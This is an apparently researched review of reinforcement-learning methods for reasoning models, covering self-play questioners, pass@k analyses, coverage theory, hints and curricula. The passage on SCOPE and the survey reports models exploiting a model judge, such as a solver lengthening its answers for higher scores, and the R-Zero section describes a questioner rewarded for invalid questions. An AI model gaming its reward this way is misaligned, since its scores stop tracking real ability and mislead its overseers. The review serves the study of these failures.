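Much of the trouble came from invalid questions. A stronger model judged 76.5% of the first round's questions valid, but only 39.5% of the fifth round's. A question with a missing condition can produce conflicting answers, and R-Zero then rewards it as if it had the right level of difficulty. Like the agent with the noisy television, the questioner earns reward from uncertainty that learning cannot remove. R-Zero's filter made matters worse by keeping questions on which the solver's answers partly agreed. Only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid.

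Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions hurt the solver by training it on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and a stronger model had repaired them in the second. The solver averaged 49.9 after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original, which is good evidence that invalid questions caused part of the decline. The questioner had also become repetitive. Three types of question made up almost 60% of a sample from the fifth round, and R-Zero's check for repetition missed many of the repeats because it compared wording instead of mathematical content.

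Their own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions and then penalises the questioner for writing them. It also compares questions by the kind of task they set. After ten rounds it scored 51.9, nearly six points above the base model. But its best score in the first five rounds was already 51.6, so the later rounds mostly preserved the improvement. It also relied on a stronger model to label the questions used to train the solver.

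Two other papers from 2026 differ on how long such gains last. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* peaked within about 50 training steps, and training beyond the second round added little or nothing. In *MM-Zero*, which applies the approach to questions about images, accuracy was still rising after five rounds. This suggests that such systems don't always stall early, although five rounds may be too few to reveal a later collapse.

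*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the approach works remarkably well where a program can check the results. Elsewhere, a model has to judge them, and the other models can learn to exploit that judge. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that a model meant to write tasks about particular documents drifted into writing generic ones when nothing checked their quality. Without a length limit, the model solving the tasks wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to score them higher.

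Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) respond in *J-Zero* by training the judge along with the other two models. They train it on pairs of answers rather than on its own scores, and assume which answer is better from how the system produced each one. For example, they prefer the solver's answer to the questioner's, and an answer the solver built up from smaller parts to one it wrote in a single attempt. They found that training the judge was the main reason their system kept improving. The method depends on those assumptions being right most of the time, and breaking a problem into parts does not always produce a better answer.

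## Reasoning models: does reward training add abilities or select among them?

A pre-trained language model, such as those behind Absolute Zero and R-Zero, starts from a much better position than Karpathy's web agents did, because it already produces some correct solutions that reward can strengthen from the first batch. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems before any reward training. It solved about 10% of them in a single attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67% at least once.

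Yue and colleagues call this head start a "double-edged sword". Reward training depends on what the model already tends to write, and attempts that stray far from that usually turn into nonsense and fail. Training may therefore only teach the model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers test this by giving the base model and the reward-trained model many attempts at the same problems. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, that problem contributes

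1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average over all the problems. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of attempts, n, and work out how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has five easier and five harder problems, and training changes the model's chance of success on each attempt as follows:

| | Each easier problem | Each harder problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
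|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model performs more than twice as well as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model does better when both get five or more. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one answer, while the base model is better for someone who can check hundreds of answers automatically.

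### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they took base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with versions that other groups had trained using GRPO. The six tests ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American competition. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

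The base models could solve most of the problems that the trained models could solve. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it along the way, on its training problems and on 821 similar problems that it had not trained on:

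| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the problems outside the training set, the first 150 updates raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by only three more points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The base model's lead at pass@256 therefore depends heavily on when training stops. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on these problems and three slightly below.

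A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. In a set of school arithmetic problems, each model had solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the researchers found correct reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model and four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain most of the base model's successes, although the AIME sample is very small.

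Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given. As with the Minecraft videos, the new successes came from examples the model had not produced itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, whereas current reward training stays within the limits of the base model.

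### What the base model has to bring

Base models differ in how much useful behaviour they already produce for reward to reinforce. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) looked for four habits in models playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The habits were backtracking after an error, checking intermediate results, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the desired answer. To reach 75, for example, a player working backwards might look for a number that divides it.

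A small Qwen model already showed these habits and improved much more with reward training than a Llama model of similar size, which mostly lacked them. The Llama model caught up when it was first trained on examples of the habits. This worked even when the examples reached wrong answers, so the model seems to have learned a better way of searching rather than particular solutions. Reward training could then strengthen that way of searching.

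Theorists study a more general property, coverage: whether the base model gives good answers enough probability for them to turn up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here π is a source of good answers, y is an answer drawn from it for question x, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the share of these good answers that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source is, so lower is better. The researchers prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for the success of "best-of-N", a method that draws about N answers and keeps the best. For training with GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

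The usual measure of pre-training, the average error in predicting the next token, can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose one model gives every good answer half the correct probability. A second model gives 99% of them the correct probability but makes the remaining 1% a million times too rare. The second has the lower average error, about 0.14 against 0.69 in natural logarithms. But it will practically never produce that last 1%, while the first can produce any good answer with only twice as many attempts as it should need. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that average error could keep improving while coverage got worse.

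*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how strict a limit coverage imposes. It counts the answers that someone has to score separately from those that the model has to generate. Its coverage coefficient, C, is the largest factor by which the best policy would raise the base model's probability of giving any answer. If the best policy gives an answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000.

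An algorithm that simply scores whatever the model happens to write may need about C scores. One that deliberately picks informative answers can manage with far fewer, however poor the base model's coverage. But any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of

min{ C, e^(R/β) }

answers from the model, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. (The second term appears because a strong penalty keeps even the best permitted policy close to the base model.) Clever exploration can therefore save the work of an expensive checker but not the cost of generating answers. The proof covers a simplified type of model in which only the last layer changes, so it is a guide to real training and not a guarantee.

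### Longer training and more attempts

Researchers at NVIDIA argue that the apparent limits come from too little exploration. They used their method, ProRL, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They report that this expanded what the model could solve, but progress eventually stalled. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) then continued training from step 3,000 with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. Several of them had also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which found that a model loses more solvable problems than it gains from reward training.

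A larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 does so 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues give another reason why larger groups help. When training raises the probability of the correct answers in a batch, it lowers the probability of everything else, including correct answers that did not appear in the batch. An answer with probability p is missing from a batch of N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so larger batches leave out fewer correct answers. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, some correct tokens lost probability when batches were small, but all of them gained when batches were very large.

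NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* gives these average scores:

| Training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps, 16 attempts | – | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| 3,000 steps, 16 attempts | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 more steps, 16 attempts | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 more steps, 512 attempts | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
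| 419 more steps, 512 attempts | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

After 98 hours, the wider search had passed what the old method reached in 134. Part of this gain came from generating answers in large groups, which used the hardware more efficiently and was about twice as fast. The share of attempts useful for training also rose, from 41% to 62%. The run in the final row took about three times as long as the old method, or about 25,000 GPU-hours across 64 GPUs, so it shows that progress can continue but isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

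The gains were small, with an average difference of a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 test questions after about 140 hours of training with each method. The difference was statistically significant, but neither method improved consistently on some of the harder tests, where Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few. The scores are good evidence that a plateau in reward training need not be final. But because they measure average success, a model could achieve them just by becoming more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

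### Why pass@256 falls

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the crossing curves that is compatible with reward training adding abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. The training also keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, rare solutions to other problems can disappear.

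In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of training weight on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% at the start to 64% by the end. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers also followed individual problems from three tests. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of these at least once, and at the end of training it solved 38. But it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, so the total fell despite the gains.

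Many of those gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail every attempt in 37% of batches of that size, so a second batch from the base model would also have "solved" some of the 265. If training had changed nothing, large gains and large losses would be about equally common. But only three of the newly solved problems had five or more correct attempts at the end of training, whereas 32 of the lost problems had five or more before it. The losses are clearly real, but the evidence for gains on individual problems is weak.

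Better evidence comes from an experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, who trained a model only on problems that it had failed in all eight current attempts. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder tests they used. Training on all problems lowered pass@256.

This is surprising, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight failed attempts. The paper's method scores each failure as −1 and still updates the model when all eight fail. Once the model solved a problem in one of its eight attempts, that problem dropped out of the update. The model therefore improved only by learning to avoid the mistakes it had just made, without ever being rewarded for a correct answer.

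That can help if one wrong answer dominates and the right answer is among the next most likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, the right answer 1% and various other wrong answers 9%. If training halves the most common answer's probability to 45% and the others grow in proportion, the right answer rises to 5.5%. In an untrained model, the right answer is no more likely than the alternatives.

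The model could also already solve many of these problems some of the time, since a model often fails eight times in a row at a problem it can sometimes solve. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from failure alone when pre-training has already made the right answer one of its more likely ones, but not that this works for problems the model never solves. For those, researchers usually supply some kind of help.

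Chen, Zheng and colleagues used their explanation to design a training method that gives most weight to problems with no successes, some to those with one to three, and none to the rest. It was the only method they tested whose pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks. On three, the difference was at most 0.4 points, so the method mostly prevented losses. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, it scored 63.3% compared with the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The method lost some single-attempt accuracy. On one benchmark of olympiad problems, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run.

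Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, agrees that the losses fall on problems the base model rarely solves, but takes the opposite approach to them. If the base model fails all eight attempts at a problem, Zhou's method uses a KL penalty to keep the model's behaviour on it close to the base model's, instead of trying to improve it. The method trains normally on all other problems. Over three training runs, it beat GRPO on both pass@1 and success over many attempts. Training on easier problems may therefore do little harm if something protects the rare solutions to harder ones. Zhou states that the method preserves existing solutions and does not discover new ones.

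The choice of reward also matters, because ordinary training rewards every correct attempt and so favours whichever solution the model finds most easily. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) instead aim to improve the best of several attempts, so a correct attempt counts only if the others in its group are wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method raised average pass@256 on five mathematics tests by 5.2% over an earlier method with the same aim, and it also did better than GRPO.

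### Four tokens in a hundred

If reward training only made a model's likely solutions more likely, researchers should be able to get the same effect without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this on the base model Qwen3-4B, using a sampling method that strongly favours complete answers the model already gives a high probability. On a fairly easy test, the method raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reward training raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, the sampling method did no better than taking the base model's most likely token at each step.

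Zhang and colleagues then looked for the decisions that mattered. They ran the base model and its reward-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. If both preferred the same next token, the base model wrote it in its usual partly random way. If they disagreed, the trained model's choice went into the answer. This happened for only about 4% of tokens, but it recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training:

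| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, taking its own favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and that word accounted for 35% of the gain. It may simply steer the base model towards more careful text. The later choices contributed more and were hard to imitate. Models trained in this way often write "Wait" before checking their work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The timing of a pause therefore seems to matter much more than knowing how to pause. Three-quarters of the replacements they examined in successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

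This result weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high average probability per token, and concluded that those solutions were already within its range. But they tested only two problems, and an average can stay high even when a few tokens are very unlikely. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution each become 100 times less likely, the solution becomes 10^20 times less likely, but the average probability per token falls by less than 5%.

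The base model could write every one of the borrowed words, but at certain points it could not reliably choose the right one. Learning to do so could be described as selection or as a new skill, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either description. It shows, however, that "selection" can involve much more than repeating a favourite answer. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that reward training creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

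### Problems with pass@k

Lucky guesses matter more as the number of attempts grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the correct one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues reduced this problem by reading solutions, removing questions that the model could guess without reasoning, and including programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Their results were similar in each case, so guessing is probably not the main cause of the crossing curves.

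The checker can also distort pass@1. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a boxed answer anywhere in a model's output, instead of requiring it in a particular place. This raised the base model's scores on every test. Some of the usual gain from reward training therefore comes from learning to present an answer in the form the checker requires.

No value of k in pass@k shows the limit of what a model can do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve every problem given enough attempts. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the reward-trained model led by 4.6 points at 128 attempts but the two models were level at 256, so stopping at 128 would have led to a different conclusion. A large k can also hide useful gains in reliability. Pass@256 hardly changes when training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 95%, although that increase could make the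 model dependable enough to use.

A fall in pass@256 does not necessarily mean a model has lost an ability. A model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate of about 1%. It might also be repeating itself. In the AIME experiment, 16 answers from the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Varied wording can also hide a narrow set of solutions. Wu and colleagues found that some reward-trained models became less predictable from one token to the next while their final answers became more alike.

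The obvious remedy is to make the trained model choose its words more randomly, but this helped only a little when Yue and colleagues tried it, and it did not close the gap to the base model. Zhang and colleagues had more success by mixing the two models. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but the lead over the base model narrowly was not. What the trained model had learned was evidently useful on problems that it could no longer solve by itself. (The mixture has to run both models for every token, so it is a way of studying the effect and not a cheap substitute for training.)

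### New to the learner and new to the world

In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. A proof can be new to the world even if the base model could have found it, so these results don't establish that reward training creates new abilities. Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt. A laboratory that ran two million attempts and checked them all by computer would have an 86% chance of finding a correct proof without any reward training.

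A solution can also be new to the learner without being new to the world. Human contestants also solved the Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved in 2024, but AlphaProof needed days of practice on variants of each problem, so the solutions may well have been new to it. Hubert and colleagues disclosed a great deal about how they trained the system, but their results do not separate the effect of practice from that of extra computing.

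A laboratory would have to disclose at least as much for a mathematical discovery to count as evidence that reward training added an ability. The most useful figure would be the base model's success rate on the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts. Whether the model had trained on closely related work would also matter. A correct proof establishes the theorem but provides none of this information. Small invented tasks give stronger evidence about learning because researchers control everything the model has seen.

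Pass@k at very large k is nevertheless a sensible measure of usefulness in mathematical research. A mathematician with a reliable proof checker needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail. Training that makes a model more dependable on familiar problems but removes its rarest solutions could therefore make it less useful for research.

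## Problems a language model never solves: hints, curricula and wider search

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task, so every group of attempts contained only failures and GRPO had nothing to learn from. The reward began to rise only when Verma switched to an easier task and increased the difficulty from there. Verma now checks before each run that some early groups contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance when to stop the run if they do not.

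More often, only some of the training problems are out of reach. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave the small open model Qwen3-1.7B 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and it failed every attempt on 147 of them. They then trained it on all 2,000 with GRPO for 1,200 steps and regularly retested it on the 147, with eight attempts at each. The share with at least one correct attempt rose to about 24% within 400 steps and then levelled off.

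The share of problems a model never solves varies a great deal. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 14,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 46.6% of them, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base did so on 25.8%.

"Never" is a slight exaggeration. When Zhu and Han retested the untrained model on the 147 problems, it solved 2.2% of them within eight attempts, or roughly one success in 360 attempts. Some failures have nothing to do with reasoning. In another of Verma's runs, a 256-token limit cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% of answers were cut off and the reward came close to its maximum.

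A model can also learn while most of its groups fail. Verma almost stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model because about 70% of its steps produced no learning signal, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps, where the average reward was 0.48.

Some methods avoid the hardest problems. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, give a model hints, but only after discarding the problems it never solves. Other researchers keep these problems and add help, such as a hint, part of a solution or a more varied set of attempts. The new behaviour could then come from the help or the reward, and separating their effects requires experiments that remove one or the other.

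### Hints written for a particular mistake

HiLL, which Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, trains two models together. The reasoner solves problems and the hinter writes hints. When all eight of the reasoner's attempts at a problem fail, HiLL does the following:

1. The hinter reads the problem, one of the failed attempts and a correct solution, and writes four hints.
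2. The system rejects any hint that gives away the answer or a key intermediate calculation.
3. The reasoner makes eight new attempts with each remaining hint added to the problem.
4. The system scores the hints. If the best one led to both successes and failures, its eight attempts replace the original eight.
5. GRPO trains the reasoner on these attempts and the hinter on the scores of its hints.

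The reasoner receives no hints when the researchers test it.

The score for a hint has two parts. If a share p of the hinted attempts succeed, the first part is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures. It is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at about 0.99, if it succeeds half the time.

By itself, this would encourage hints that do the difficult part of the problem. Suppose the reasoner keeps failing because it does not factorise an expression. If a hint suggests factorising, the reasoner still has to find the factors, but a hint that states them removes that work. The reasoner may learn to use hints of the second kind and still fail without them.

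The second part of the score therefore penalises reliance on the hint. For a correct attempt a at question q with hint h, Xia and colleagues define reliance as

ρ = log π(a | q + h) − log π(a | q)

This measures how much more likely the hint made that solution. Let p_h be the reasoner's chance of success with the hint and p₀ its chance without it. The average reliance of correct attempts equals log(p_h/p₀) plus a term for how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. That term cannot be negative, so

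p₀ ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

where ρ is now the average. If the reasoner succeeds half the time with a hint, and the average reliance corresponds to solutions becoming ten times more likely, it must already succeed at least 5% of the time without the hint. If they become 10,000 times more likely, the guarantee falls to 0.005%. The inequality describes the reasoner before the update. It is plausible that training on low-reliance solutions will help more once the hint is gone, but the proof does not establish this.

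The guarantee also does not apply to the score HiLL actually uses, which divides reliance by the length of the solution. A reliance of 0.01 per token lowers the score by only about 3%, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10, meaning the hint made the solution about 22,000 times more likely. The score may still be useful for comparing hints.

Xia and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 37.8% before training, 41.1% after ordinary GRPO, 42.7% with hints but no penalty, and 44.2% with the full HiLL method. The figures for a smaller Llama model were 17.8%, 21.9%, 23.7% and 24.6%. Ordinary GRPO therefore accounted for about half of the total gain for Qwen and 60% for Llama. A HiLL step also took 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama, so part of HiLL's advantage may come from extra computing.

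The penalty made hints shorter and more general. For one geometry problem, the full method produced an 18-word hint that suggested a strategy, and 13% of attempts with that hint succeeded. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words and set up most of the algebra, and 38% succeeded. The system did not always keep the answer out of its hints, though. One problem asks for the length of a trapezoid's shorter diagonal, which is exactly 25, and its hint mentions "a result just above 25".

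### Revealing a solution and then withdrawing it

Zhu and Han used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write step-by-step solutions to the 147 problems. They then measured how often the untrained Qwen model solved a problem within eight attempts when it could see part of the solution:

| Share of the solution shown | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
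| Three-quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

One impossible problem thus becomes a series of easier ones. Go-Explore similarly trained a network starting near the end of a recorded game, then gradually moved the starting point back.

For each problem, Zhu and Han's method limits how many steps of the solution the model may see. At first the limit is the whole solution. Each time the problem comes up, the method shows a random number of steps up to the limit. If at least half of the attempts succeed, that number becomes the new limit. The limit never rises, because a failure early in training is weak evidence of what the model will be able to do later. By the end of training, the model saw no steps in about 60% of cases, compared with 40% for an earlier method that gave more help after failures.

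They trained on only 128 of the problems, leaving out those that the teacher also failed and a few with long solutions. The model then solved 70.0% of 90 AIME problems, with 256 unaided attempts at each. The base model solved 57.8%, and a model trained with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems solved 60.0%. The first model thus solved nine more problems than the GRPO model, without a teacher's solution to any of them.

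### Turning human solutions into the model's own

Many competition problems come with solutions written by people. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training the model to imitate these solutions worked much worse than letting it write its own version, even after later reward training. They suggest that the human solutions are too unlike the way the model reasons.

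ReGFT shows the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution and asks it to solve the problem itself. It then trains the model to imitate the attempts that reach the correct answer, together with correct ones the model produced without help. It uses only problems that the model originally solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts. Reward training follows, with no solutions shown.

Wu and colleagues tested the guidance on 4,428 olympiad problems, with 64 attempts at each. Qwen3-4B solved 68.6% unaided and 70.8% with the partial solutions. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with guidance, but another 3.6% only without it. Luck probably explains part of both figures, so the 5.9% likely overstates how many problems the guidance made solvable. They attribute many of the remaining failures to advanced mathematics that the model could not follow and to a checker that could not grade proofs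 reliably.

### A curriculum that follows the model's limits

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine teaching with a changing choice of problems. Their method, boundary-aware Curriculum RL, has three stages:

1. **Exploration.** The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, in three separate runs. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs on average before its first success. "Frontier" problems take between 33 and 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems remain unsolved.
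2. **Teaching.** A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. **Reward training.** GRPO trains the model on a range of difficulties that includes the hardest problems but also enough that it sometimes solves.

The researchers repeat all three stages twice more, sorting the problems again each time.

The evaluation covered five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, a base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 others that they had solved before.

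The −0.5 is an average across models with very different results. Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 by an average of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 15 for Llama 3.1. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did slightly better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

The base models' scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8% of MATH-500 in a single attempt, while Xia and colleagues measured 75.7%. A model that DeepSeek had reported at 86% on AIME 2024 scored 0% in Cai and colleagues' tests. A tight limit on answer length could explain these low scores, as it did in Verma's run. If so, the model may have failed some of the "unsolvable" problems because it reached the limit before finishing, and the curriculum may partly have taught it to write shorter answers. Some single-attempt scores also differ between the paper's tables.

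The experiments do not include a run with the teacher's solutions but no reward, or one with the same choice of problems but no teacher. They are evidence that the combined method can work better than ordinary RLVR, but they cannot show which part of it mattered.

### Removing the help or the reward

A clearer test comes from Q, a programming language for financial databases that looks very different from common languages such as Python. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses solved examples of other problems as help. At the start of training, half of the prompts include two short Q programs, chosen from a bank of 50 to match the topic. The other half include none, so the model also has to practise without examples from the beginning. The share of prompts with examples then falls steadily to zero.

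The table compares this experiment with two of the earlier ones. The Q figures give the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and the others are average scores on nine and three tests.

| Experiment | Starting model | Help only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, Q programming | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 26.3 |
| Gradually withdrawn solutions, nine tests | 36.8 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
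| Reference-guided fine-tuning, three tests | 45.5 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

"Help only" means something different in each row. For Q, the untrained model saw examples in its prompt. In Zhu and Han's experiment, the model imitated the teacher's full solutions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it imitated the solutions it had written with guidance.

Help alone achieved little in any of the experiments. In the two on mathematics, reward alone produced most of the total gain: 7.5 of 10.5 points for Zhu and Han, and 10.3 of 11.8 for Wu and colleagues. But these averages include many problems that the models could already solve sometimes. Zhu and Han also tested a separate set of 22 problems, each of which the base model had failed 64 times. The base model solved 0.6% of these in a single attempt, compared with 23.9% after ordinary GRPO and 31.8% after training with the teacher's solutions. Most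 of this improvement also came from reward training without a teacher, but 22 problems is a very small sample.

The comparison may understate how much a teacher's solutions can help. Zhu and Han's imitation run learned from 128 written solutions, while the reward run also learned from more than a million attempts of its own. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the imitation run would have done better with solutions in the model's own style.

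For Q, it makes little sense to divide the credit between the two methods, because together they gained 26.3 points, while their separate gains add up to only 5.4. This is probably because the examples made correct programs common enough for the reward to strengthen them, and the model kept the ability after the examples were removed.

Examples can also lower a model's success rate. Agashe and colleagues repeated some of their experiments using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Examples raised Qwen's success rate from 20.3% to 67.3% on sorting words, but lowered it from 8.7% to 1.7% on a task that involved rotating and flipping grids of numbers.

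### Searching without a teacher

The simplest way to find a rare success is to make more attempts at each problem, as BroRL did with 512 attempts per problem. Wu and colleagues kept the total at 8,192 attempts per step and compared groups of 16 attempts at each of 512 problems with groups of 64 at each of 128 problems. Without guided fine-tuning, the larger groups raised the average on the three tests from 51.2 to 55.8. This gain of 4.6 points was about three times what the human solutions added when groups were large, so in this case concentrating the search on fewer problems helped more than bringing in outside knowledge.

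Guo and colleagues doubled the group size from 8 to 16 while training two models only on problems that the base model had never solved. Single-attempt scores rose for both models, but average pass@32 rose from 44.8% to 50.7% for the smaller model and fell from 62.8% to 58.9% for the larger one. When they trained on the full set of problems, doubling the group size barely changed the smaller model's pass@32 and raised the larger model's from 64.0% to 68.8%.

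Another approach is to make the attempts more varied with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more possible next words. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), ordinary GRPO eventually collapsed, and adding an entropy bonus made it collapse sooner. The bonus made irrelevant words such as "cost" more likely, without protecting words such as "wait" and "however" that can start a new line of reasoning. Even a small amount of noise matters in a long answer, because a one-in-1,000 chance of an irrelevant word at each position puts about eight of them in an 8,000-token solution.

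Huang and colleagues instead protect only the more plausible of the unlikely words. They treat a word as noise if its probability is less than 2% of that of the most likely word at that point. When one of the remaining rare words appears in a below-average attempt, a penalty stops training from pushing the word's probability too close to zero. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps, and a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics tests, 2.66 points above earlier methods. But the penalty has no effect on a problem that the model never solves, because when all attempts fail, none of them is below average.

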